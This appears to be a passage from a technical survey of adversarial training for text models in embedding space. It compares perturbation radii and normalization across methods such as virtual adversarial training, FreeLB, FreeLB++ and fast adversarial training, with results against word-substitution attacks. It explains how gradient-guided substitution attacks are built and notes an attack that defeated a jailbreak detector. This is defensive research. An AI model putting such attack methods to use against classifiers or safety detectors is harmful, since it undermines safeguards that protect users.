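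This is less of a problem for fine-tuning, which changes the embedding layer only slightly, according to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026). The figures in *LLaCO* are consistent with this, since Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on the same base have almost identical median cosines, 0.212 and 0.213. Distances measured before fine-tuning should therefore remain roughly valid afterward.

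The arrangement of embeddings around a token can also vary widely within a single model. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested whether these embeddings form a fairly flat and smooth surface, and found that in several open models they often did not. A radius that works for one token may therefore be wrong for another.

Words with nearby embeddings can also differ in meaning. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, and antonyms often occur in similar contexts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the pairs "east" and "west" and "fast" and "slow" as examples. The problem persists in newer models. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) groups token embeddings into clusters and notes that antonyms frequently share one. *Do Language Models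 Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) finds that cosine similarity is a poor way to tell synonyms from antonyms. In the Pythia language models, the embedding layer separates the two modestly, and the difference disappears in later layers.

If "slow" is closer to "fast" than "quick" is, any ball around "fast" that contains "quick" also contains "slow". Training on the whole ball would teach the model to treat a fast delivery and a slow one alike. Counter-fitting reduces this problem in the vectors that attackers use to find substitute words, but it does not change the attacked model's own embeddings.

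A token also has one embedding for all its senses, as Roth and colleagues point out. The displacement from "recommend" to "urge" is the same in a film review as in a travel warning, although the substitution makes sense only in the warning. A radius around a word's embedding therefore cannot separate substitutions that fit the sentence from those that do not.

If an attacker replaces several words, the total displacement is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements, so two substitutions of lengths 0.3 and 0.9 give √(0.09 + 0.81), or 0.95. Formento and colleagues allow attacks to change up to 30% of the words. If each word is one token, all embeddings have the same length, and each substitution moves a word by 1.17 times that length, the total displacement is √0.3 × 1.17, or 64% of the norm of the whole text. This share does not shrink in longer texts, because the number of substitutions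 grows with the length. It is about ten times the share of an image's norm that the usual CIFAR-10 radius allows.

Finally, a substitution can change the number of tokens. If the old word is one token and the new word is two, a text of 25 tokens becomes a text of 26. The two embedding matrices then have different shapes, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Adding an empty row to the shorter text does not help, because every later token has moved down by one row. Subtraction would compare each of these tokens with its neighbour and give a large displacement for unchanged words. Chen and colleagues' guarantee therefore excludes attacks that greatly change the number of tokens.

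### Why gradients mislead over long distances

The length of a substitution also affects how well an attacker or a trainer can predict what it will do. The exact method is to make the substitution, run the model and see how the loss changes. With thousands of candidates for every position, this takes too long. A common shortcut uses the gradient g of the loss with respect to the old word's embedding:

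L(new) − L(old) ≈ g · (e(new) − e(old))

The first-order estimate of a substitution's effect is the dot product of the gradient at that position and the displacement from the old word's embedding to the new one's. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all positions, so each candidate then needs only one dot product. Roth and colleagues explain that the dot product works better than the angle between the vectors because it accounts for the displacement's length as well as its direction.

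The method is still in use. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token of an answer contributes to the score from a reward model (a model trained to grade answers). Replacing the tokens one at a time would take one forward pass per token, while the estimate takes a single backward pass.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, so its error comes from the curvature of the loss. If the loss initially rises at a rate of 1 in the direction of the new word, and this rate falls by 2 for every unit travelled, then the true change after a distance t is t − t², while the estimate is t.

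| Distance t | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.17 | 1.17 | −0.20 |

The estimate is 1% too high at a distance of 0.01 and 11% too high at 0.1. At 1.17, it has the wrong sign, so a substitution that seems to harm the model's performance improves it. The absolute error grows with the square of the distance. The curvature in this example is invented, and the distance at which the estimate fails depends on the model.

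*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same expansion to study why two prompts with the same meaning get different answers. It assumes that the prompts' representations are close enough for the expansion's error to vanish. For input embeddings, the distances in Llama and Qwen make this assumption doubtful for most single-word changes.

According to Roth and colleagues, the estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the text and that the other words stay the same, and probably neither assumption holds in most cases. They add that attacks based on the estimate still usually succeed. An attacker needs only one harmful substitution among many candidates, and so can tolerate a poor ranking of them.

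Poor rankings may still weaken an attack. Formento and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained BERT classifier of film reviews in two ways. The classifier kept an accuracy of 55.6% when gradients guided the choice of words, but only 13.8% against TextFooler, which tries the candidates on the model. The two attacks also differ in other respects, so the gap does not measure the estimate's error alone.

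In a linear model, by contrast, the gradient predicts the effect of a word substitution however far the substitution moves the embedding, because the model's output has no curvature. The jailbreak detector in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* is linear in the embeddings it receives. A gradient-guided attack on it succeeded every time, while an attack that tried substitutions without using gradients succeeded 93.3% of the time.

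Attackers can combine speed and accuracy by using gradients to shortlist candidate substitutions and then running the model on each one, a method Roth and colleagues also describe. Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss over a long distance, but it isn't constrained to end at the embedding of a word.

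## Text classifiers in 2016: a radius of 5 on normalized embeddings

Miyato and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied adversarial training to a text model. Their main test was IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and another 50,000 without labels. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time. They first trained it to predict the next word in the reviews, which gave it useful embeddings, and then trained it to classify the reviews. Adversarial training added only one setting to tune, the radius ε, and a value of 5 worked well.

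### One step for the whole review

The method joins the embeddings of a review end to end into one long vector s and computes

δ = −ε g / ‖g‖2, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

Here p(y | s; θ) is the model's probability for the correct label, and g is the gradient of its logarithm. The minus sign points δ in the direction in which that probability falls fastest. The single step has length ε, so it needs no projection.

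The limit applies to the whole review, so each word's embedding moves a distance proportional to the length of its gradient. If the gradients for the words in "a dull film" have lengths 1, 8 and 4, the whole gradient has a length of √(1 + 64 + 16) = 9. With ε = 5, "a" moves by 0.56, "dull" by 4.44 and "film" by 2.22.

The trainer adds the loss on the perturbed review to the ordinary loss and updates the model to reduce the sum. The update treats δ as a constant, and the trainer computes a new δ at the next step.

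### Virtual adversarial training

This formula needs the correct label, so it cannot use the 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Virtual adversarial training can use them because it replaces the correct label with the model's current prediction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) calls such labels "virtual" because the model generates them. The trainer looks for the δ that changes the prediction most, then trains the model so that this δ changes the prediction less.

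The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction p for the original text and the prediction q for the perturbed one:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

If the model rates a review 80% likely to be positive before the perturbation and 60% after it, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It is zero when the two predictions agree.

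They always agree at δ = 0. The divergence has its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The trainer therefore adds a small random vector d to the text and takes the gradient at that point:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖2, where g = ∇ KL(p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + d)), taken at s + d

For small d, the divergence is roughly ½ dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, so its gradient is roughly Hd. Multiplying by H stretches d most in the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive. Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures 100 and 1, and d is proportional to (0.6, 0.8). Then Hd is proportional to (60, 0.8), which points almost entirely in the first, more sensitive direction.

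Repeating the multiplication would bring δ closer to that direction, but one round seems to be enough. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labels had error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four rounds.

### Escape by growing embeddings

Training can make a model less sensitive to perturbations of a fixed size by lengthening its embeddings and shrinking its weights to match. Consider a model whose embeddings are single numbers, which it multiplies by a weight. With an embedding of 2 and a weight of 1, the output is 2, and a perturbation of 0.5 shifts it by 0.5. Suppose training makes every embedding ten times larger and the weight ten times smaller, so that the embedding becomes 20 and the weight 0.1. The output for every real text stays the same, but the same perturbation now shifts it by only 0.05.

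Miyato and colleagues call this a "pathological solution". To rule it out, they replace each embedding vₖ with a normalized one:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) = Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ and Var(v) = Σⱼ fⱼ(vⱼ − E(v))²

The weight fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training texts, and the calculation treats each entry of the embedding separately. Suppose a vocabulary has three words with frequencies of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first entries of their embeddings are 1, 3 and −1. The weighted mean is 1 and the variance is 2, so the normalized entries are 0, 1.41 and −1.41. If training makes all three entries ten times larger, the mean rises to 10 and the variance to 200, but the normalized entries stay the same.

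Weighting by frequency gives each entry of the normalized embeddings a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over running text, however many rare words the vocabulary contains. These are only averages, so a word with frequency f can still have an entry as large as 1/√f, which is 100 for a word that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text. In principle, a model could therefore make its rare words less sensitive to perturbations by lengthening their embeddings.

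Normalization did not by itself improve the classifier. With ordinary training, the error rate on IMDB was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

*DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced the language model of that name, reports that embedding lengths vary among words and models, and that this variation is greater in models with billions of parameters and makes adversarial training unstable. The solution was again to normalize the embeddings before perturbing them, which helped the largest models most.

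### How large a radius of 5 is

On IMDB, each embedding has 256 entries. Since each normalized entry has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the expected squared length of an embedding is 256, and a typical length is 16. An average review has 239 words, or 61,184 entries, so the typical length of the whole input vector is √61,184, or about 247. A radius of 5 is about 2% of that length. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, each word's embedding moves by 5/√239, or about 0.32.

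The attacker can also apply the whole perturbation to one word. The embeddings of two words drawn at random from the text have an expected squared distance of 256 + 256 = 512, so they are about 22.6 apart. A perturbation of length 5 is 22% of that distance.

The table compares this radius with the usual one for CIFAR-10, using the same assumed image brightness as before.

| | CIFAR-10 photograph | Average IMDB review |
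|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the input | 3,072 | 61,184 |
| Radius as stated | 8/255, or 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5 (ℓ2) |
| Greatest ℓ2 length of the perturbation | 1.74 | 5 |
| Typical ℓ2 length of the input | 27.7 | 247 |
| Relative radius | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Relative to the length of the input vector, the text radius is only a third as large as the image radius, although its absolute value is 160 times as large. This relative gap would be wider if the images were also shifted to a mean of 0, because subtracting the average brightness shortens the image vector without changing the perturbation.

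Much of the apparent difference in size comes from the choice of norm. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) tuned the radius on MNIST digits, searching between 0.05 and 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm and between 1 and 3 under the ℓ2 norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so perturbations within ℓ∞ radii of 0.05 and 0.1 can have ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.4 and 2.8, respectively. The two search ranges therefore allow perturbations of nearly the same length, although the radii differ by a factor of 20 or more.

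Virtual adversarial training on images is a closer comparison for the text radius of 5 than the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, which was meant for defence. Both the text and image versions are meant for regularization and use the same norm. *vat tf*, the published code for the 2017 image experiments, sets ε to 10 for CIFAR-10. It first whitens the images, which removes correlations between pixel values and gives the values equal variance. If that variance is 1, a typical image has a length of √3,072, or about 55, and the relative radius is 18%. According to *Virtual Adversarial Training*, the perturbed CIFAR-10 images at the best radius were "on the verge of total corruption". Regularization therefore does not always require a small perturbation, and the 2% for text is low even compared with images perturbed for the same purpose.

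A fixed radius also affects short texts more than long ones. The next table applies ε = 5 to reviews of different lengths. The last row is the maximum number of perturbed words, because Miyato and colleagues perturbed at most 400 words from each end of a review.

| Words perturbed | Typical length of the input | Relative radius | Movement per word if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 7.0% | 1.12 |
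| 239 | 247 | 2.0% | 0.32 |
| 800 | 453 | 1.1% | 0.18 |

Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, removed this dependence on length. Their model labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They normalized the embeddings in the same way but set ε = α√D, where D is the number of entries in the input for the whole sentence. Since the input for a normalized sentence typically has a norm of about √D, α is the relative radius. They tuned α separately for each collection of texts and chose 1% for two, one English and one Spanish, and 5% for the rest. The 2% for an average film review lies between these values.

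### Results on film reviews

Miyato and colleagues tuned ε separately for each method on held-out reviews to get the error rates below. They report that an ε of 5 "performs very well for both" adversarial and virtual adversarial training, and they used that value to compare the two methods during training.

| Training method | Error rate on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
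| Random noise, all reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | 6.09% |

Virtual adversarial training reduced the number of misclassified reviews by a fifth, or about 370 of the 25,000 in the test set. The best earlier error rate was 5.94%, from a more complex model that processed each review in both directions.

The gain may depend on how well the ordinary classifier was trained. Other programmers later reimplemented the method of Miyato and colleagues at Miyato's suggestion and ran it with a radius setting of 5. Their ordinary classifier had an error rate of only 6.62%, which adversarial training lowered to 6.35% and virtual adversarial training to 5.82%. The last figure is almost the same as in the original experiment, but the improvement is only about half as large.

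Virtual adversarial training also improved the results on product reviews, news articles and Wikipedia pages. But on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of one-sentence film reviews, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. This dataset has only 9,596 labelled training examples, averaging 20 words each, and Miyato and colleagues added 7.9 million unlabelled ones. They suspect that the loss on the unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on the labelled ones, so the model learned to give consistent answers more than correct ones. On a conference poster, they add that wrong labels may have spread from one text to another. Combining the two methods reduced the error rate to 16.6%.

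### Random noise as a control

Miyato and colleagues used random noise as a control to show how much of the improvement comes from training on varied inputs alone. On the labelled reviews, noise lowered the error rate by 0.19 percentage points and adversarial training lowered it by 1.18, about six times as much. With the unlabelled reviews included, the reductions were 0.61 and 1.48 points.

Random noise is weaker because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The embedded review has 61,184 entries, so noise of length 5 typically moves it only 5/√61,184, or about 0.02, in the direction of the gradient, while an adversarial perturbation moves it the full 5.

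Lengthening the noise does not make up for this. For the MNIST digits, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* searched noise lengths from 5 to 15, several times the adversarial range. Noise reduced the error rate from 1.11% to 0.84%, compared with 0.64% for virtual adversarial training. The longer noise smooths the model's predictions in every direction, including directions in which they should change.

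Noise can be much more effective in other tasks. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to the embeddings while training language models to follow instructions. GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2-7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 29.8% of the time when it was trained on the Alpaca dataset without noise, and 64.7% of the time when it was trained with noise. The noise had a typical length of α/√3 over the whole text, or 2.9 for α = 5, but this length cannot be compared with the radius for IMDB because the embeddings were not normalized.

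Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, because their models copied the exact wording of the training answers less often. The models also wrote longer answers, which evaluators tend to prefer, but Jain and colleagues argue that length alone cannot explain the improvement. The experiment shows that noise can be a strong regularizer for open-ended writing. The result for classifiers still stands, since that experiment compared noise with adversarial perturbations on the same data.

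### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Like many antonyms, "good" and "bad" have similar embeddings after training to predict the next word, which is unhelpful for classifying film reviews. Miyato and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of both words by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

| Training method | Rank of "bad" among the neighbours of "good" | Rank of "good" among the neighbours of "bad" | Cosine distance |
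|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3rd | 4th | 0.361 |
| Random noise | 6th | 4th | 0.377 |
| Adversarial | 19th | 36th | 0.463 |
| Virtual adversarial | 21st | 36th | 0.464 |

When the two embeddings are close, a short perturbation can move a favourable review much of the way towards an unfavourable one. Adversarial training penalizes this, and moving the words apart can reduce the penalty. Normalization prevents the model from lengthening all the embeddings together, but it can still rearrange them. Words of similar sentiment moved closer together. The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" had cosine distances of 0.244 to 0.399 after ordinary training or training with noise, and 0.159 to 0.331 after either kind of adversarial training.

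These distances are still large compared with the radius of 5. If both words have the typical normalized length of 16, "good" and "bad" are 13.6 apart after ordinary training and 15.4 apart after virtual adversarial training. Even the closest neighbour of "great" is about 9 away, so a perturbation of that radius cannot reach it.

### A regularizer tested as a defence

Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as a regularizer, since a perturbed embedding matches no word. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested it as a defence. They attacked IMDB classifiers with two algorithms, Genetic and PWWS, that replace words with others of similar meaning. An ordinarily trained LSTM was 1.0% accurate under Genetic and 0.2% under PWWS. Training within an ℓ2 ball, as Miyato and colleagues had done, raised these figures to 20.1%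 and 11.7%. The same training raised the accuracy of a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, from 7.0% to 36.7% under Genetic and from 11.3% to 46.2% under PWWS.

The regularizer thus gives some protection against real word substitutions, but most attacks on the LSTM still succeeded. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the region's shape, because a ball often fits the positions of the permitted substitutes poorly. Their method, which builds a separate region from each word's substitutes, kept the LSTM's accuracy at 79.0% and 77.1%. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) had already directed perturbations toward the embeddings of real words, but still limited them to a ball.

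## FreeLB and FreeLB++: fine-tuning BERT with a small radius, then with none

By 2019, researchers usually built a text classifier by fine-tuning a large model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which had already been trained on a great deal of text. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on the task at hand. FreeLB, introduced by Zhu and colleagues, adds adversarial perturbations during fine-tuning. Like Miyato and colleagues' method, it aims to improve accuracy on ordinary text, but it leaves the embeddings unnormalized.

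### How FreeLB works

The name is short for "free large-batch" training. For each batch of texts, the trainer goes through four steps.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ₀ for each text. Each entry lies between −ε/√N and ε/√N, where N is the number of entries in the text's embedding matrix.
2. Run the model on X + δ and compute gradients backwards through the network. One pass gives both the gradient for the model's parameters and the gradient for δ. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
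3. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient. If its Frobenius norm over the whole text now exceeds ε, shrink it back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has made K passes, then update the parameters once, using the total.

Ordinary PGD with K steps needs K passes to find a perturbation and one more to train on it, and it discards the parameter gradients from the first K passes. FreeLB uses those gradients to update the model, which is why it is called "free". With 32 texts in a batch and K = 3, each update uses gradients from 96 perturbed texts, which is the "large batch" that "LB" stands for.

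The model therefore trains on a series of points at increasing distances instead of one. Zhu and colleagues describe the point after t steps as an approximate worst case within the overlap of two balls, one of radius αt around the random start and one of radius ε around the original text.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa also uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. If that part changes between passes, each step attacks a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same part switched off for all K passes. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this raised RoBERTa's median score from 69.3 to 71.1, compared with 67.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

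### The radii for each task

The first three columns of numbers below are the best settings Zhu and colleagues found for eight GLUE tasks, apparently with RoBERTa. The last two columns are calculated from them. A number drawn uniformly from −a to a has a mean square of a²/3, so the random start has a typical length of ε/√3, or 0.58ε. The distance climbed is (K − 1)α, because FreeLB computes a K-th step but never trains on its result.

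| Task | ε | α | K | Typical length of the random start | Distance climbed by the last training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| RTE (a small relative of MNLI) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
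| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20 | 0.025 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A ninth task, WNLI, has a far smaller radius of 0.01.

The perturbations are smaller than the stated radius suggests. For SST-2, the last training point combines random noise of length 0.35 with a single gradient step of 0.1. The two are almost perpendicular, so the total length is about √(0.35² + 0.1²), or 0.36, well below the permitted 0.6. The same calculation gives a length below ε for every task in the table, so the projection in step 3 rarely changes a training point. In practice, ε mostly sets the amount of noise, while α and K determine how far gradient ascent moves the perturbation.

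To convert these numbers to relative radii, we need the length of the embeddings, which FreeLB does not fix. If a text has n tokens with embeddings of length L, its Frobenius norm is L√n and the relative radius is ε/(L√n). For 25 tokens and L = 1, the radii from 0.15 to 0.6 are 3% to 12% of the text's norm, and a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, moves each token's embedding by 0.03 to 0.12. Embeddings twice as long would halve the percentages.

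### What a small radius gained

FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. BERT's gain varied by task. Its score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE and from 52.1 to 54.5 on CoLA, but only from 93.5 to 93.6 on SST-2, and it fell slightly on MRPC. A regularizer should help most where training data are scarce. RTE and CoLA fit that expectation, as CoLA has 8,500 training examples and SST-2 has 67,000. MRPC does not fit it, because it has even fewer examples than CoLA.

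Zhu and colleagues also measured how sensitive the fine-tuned models were to perturbations. They took texts that every model classified correctly and used 2,000 steps of PGD to find the largest rise in loss near each one. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.0128 after standard PGD training, about twenty times the rise after ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE and MRPC, PGD training reduced sensitivity, though less than FreeLB did. The rises varied so widely between texts that the medians are a poor guide to the worst cases, and the test perturbed embeddings rather than changing words.

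### Image features and word embeddings in one model

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, adapted FreeLB to models that answer questions about pictures. A fixed object detector turns regions of the picture into feature vectors, which the model takes as input alongside the word embeddings. Their method, VILLA, perturbs the feature vectors and the word embeddings, but not the pixels.

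It perturbs one kind of input at a time. The adversarial part of the training loss is

max over ‖δ_img‖ ≤ ε of L(x_img + δ_img, x_txt, y) + max over ‖δ_txt‖ ≤ ε of L(x_img, x_txt + δ_txt, y)

Both limits are on Frobenius norms, and the formula uses a single ε for both. Even with the same value, the relative radii would differ unless the matrices of feature vectors and word embeddings had equal norms. A further term penalizes changes in the model's predicted probabilities, much as virtual adversarial training does, but it adds the KL divergences in both directions.

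VILLA raised the score of UNITER-large, a leading model of the time, from 74.02 to 74.87 on a visual question-answering test and from 62.8 to 65.7 on a test of visual common sense. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020), two of the four reviewers asked how perturbing embeddings compares with perturbing pixels. Gan and colleagues replied that pixel perturbations generally make image classifiers less accurate on clean data, whereas perturbing embeddings made their own models more accurate.

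That answer ignores the size of the perturbations, which may be part of the explanation. A feature vector, like a word embedding, has no fixed range, and a slightly altered one may not correspond to any picture. VILLA also uses its perturbations only as a regularizer, so they did not have to be large enough to defend against an attacker. A fair test would perturb pixels and features in the same model at several relative radii. The reviewers also asked whether VILLA protects against attackers who alter the actual picture or question, which can't be determined from better scores on clean data.

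### Removing the bound

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested ten existing defences for text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT with each defence and attacked the resulting models with three algorithms that alter words: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. They used news items from AG News, which average 44 words, and film reviews from IMDB, which average 208.

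They also limited the attacks. An attack could choose from at most 50 substitutes per word, could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a review, and had to keep the altered text's similarity score at 0.84 or more. It could query the model at most 50 times per word of text. Without such limits, some attacks change every word in a sentence.

FreeLB gave modest protection. Li and colleagues then created FreeLB++ by removing the projection and increasing the number of gradient ascent steps on the perturbation, to 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

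| Data and training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News, FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB, ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB, FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

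FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy of all the defences under five of the six attacks and lost no accuracy on unaltered text. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where it did slightly worse than FreeLB.

The comparison favoured methods like FreeLB++ that do not need the attackers' lists of synonyms, because defenders could not see those lists. SAFER, which averages a model's predictions over copies of the text with randomly substituted synonyms, kept 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News without the attacker's list and 46.6% with it. FreeLB++ reached 51.5%, better than SAFER even with the list. Keeping the list secret is also more realistic, since defenders cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses.

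### Why a radius of 1 is the same as none

Li and colleagues trained BERT with several values of ε and with no limit to isolate the effect of the radius. The accuracies on unaltered text indicate that they used AG News.

| Method | ε | Accuracy on unaltered text | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
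| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| PGD | none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| FreeLB | none | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with ε on unaltered text and under attack. The table supports this for accuracy under TextFooler. But FreeLB's accuracy on unaltered text is lowest at the largest ε, and its accuracy under BERT-Attack is highest at the smallest ε.

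The rows for ε = 1 and for no limit are identical because the perturbation never gets as far as 1. Dividing the gradient by its own norm gives every step a length of exactly α. By the triangle inequality, one step can lengthen the perturbation by at most α:

‖δₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖δₜ‖ + α

After K steps, therefore,

‖δ_K‖ ≤ ‖δ₀‖ + Kα

The initial perturbation is usually small, so after K steps of size α the perturbation's length is at most about Kα. Ten steps of 0.03 reach 0.3 if they all point the same way. A limit of 1 then has no effect, while a limit of 0.1 cuts the perturbation to a third of its length. If the steps were all perpendicular to each other, they would move the perturbation only √10 × 0.03, or about 0.09, from its starting point, and even the limit of 0.1 would hardly matter.

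The path seems to be fairly straight. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) compared single-step perturbations with multi-step ones and found that more than 90% of the entries had the same sign. If the entries are normally distributed, 90% agreement corresponds to an angle of only 18 degrees between the two perturbations. So when a method has no stated radius, Kα is a reasonable guide to the true one.

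Without the bound, the step count and step size determine the radius. Li and colleagues varied the number of steps and found that accuracy on unaltered text peaked at 5. Accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and at 30 for FreeLB++, and declined beyond that. The distances at which the two methods train may differ less than these step counts do, because PGD trains only on the final point, 10 steps out, whereas FreeLB++ with K = 30 trains on the points after 0 to 29 steps, which are 14.5 steps out on average.

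The table also shows that some of the "unbounded" perturbations were longer than 0.1, because a limit of 0.1 changed the results, and that probably none were longer than 1, because a limit of 1 changed nothing. All the GLUE radii that Zhu and colleagues used in 2019 fall between 0.1 and 1, except the 0.01 for WNLI. Li and colleagues cite them for 0.01 as a typical value, so the FreeLB they improved on may have had a much smaller radius than the original usually did. Part of the gain from "removing" the bound could come from returning to the earlier radii, with more steps to make use of them.

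### Drift into unrelated words

Enough steps of gradient ascent move an embedding close to that of another word. Formento and colleagues ran FreeLB++ on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods, then replaced each perturbed embedding with the nearest token. In the phrase "already lost out on the majors", "already" became "strong" and "out on" became "partners love". Later in the item, "could be" became "xiao ko".

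Readers would not accept these as synonyms, but the model is still trained to predict the original label. Formento and colleagues report that adversarial training works less well when it uses too many steps and so changes tokens frequently. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline beyond the best number of steps, and the two groups offer much the same explanation, that the perturbed examples become too different from real ones.

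The golf example is extreme because it used about 30 steps of size 5, so Kα is about 150, or 250 times the largest radius in the GLUE table. It shows where gradient ascent eventually leads, but it is weak evidence of where a run with small steps ends up. Real substitutions don't always keep the meaning either. For the same news item, TextFooler changed "majors", the big golf tournaments, to "commandant", and Formento and colleagues mark this as a good change.

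Taking many gradient ascent steps also slows training. In the same paper, training BERT on short film reviews took nearly 13 times as long with FreeLB++ as without it, and accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose only from 13.8% to 16.4%.

### One step and more epochs

If one step points almost the same way as several, the extra steps may be a waste of time. Yang and colleagues therefore take a single step and spend the time saved on more epochs, or passes through the training data. Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), computes

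δ₀ = u ⊙ sign(δ′) / √(nd)

δ = δ₀ + ε g / ‖g‖2

Here n is the number of words, d is the number of entries per embedding, and g is the gradient at δ₀. The entries of u are random numbers between 0 and 0.05, and δ′ is the same text's perturbation from the previous epoch. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the new starting perturbation has entries of random size with the same signs as δ′. Yang and colleagues chose this start because 77% to 97% of the signs stayed the same from one epoch to the next.

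The value of ε is 0.2. There is no projection, so this is the length of the step rather than an upper limit on it. The initial perturbation adds about 0.05/√3, or 0.03, so the total perturbation has a length of at most about 0.23.

PGD with T steps takes T + 1 backward passes per text in each epoch, while FAT takes 2. Ten epochs of PGD with five steps therefore take 60 passes per text, the same as 30 epochs of FAT. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler.

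| Training | Backward passes per text | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 60 | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| FAT, 10 epochs | 20 | 37.8% | 37.1% | 29.1% |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 60 | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered text stayed level or rose slightly. Yang and colleagues took the first two rows from published results, but ran all the methods themselves on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. Accuracy on DBpedia under TextFooler was 19.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 66.5% after PGD and 92.0% after FAT. These figures are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups set different limits on the attacks.

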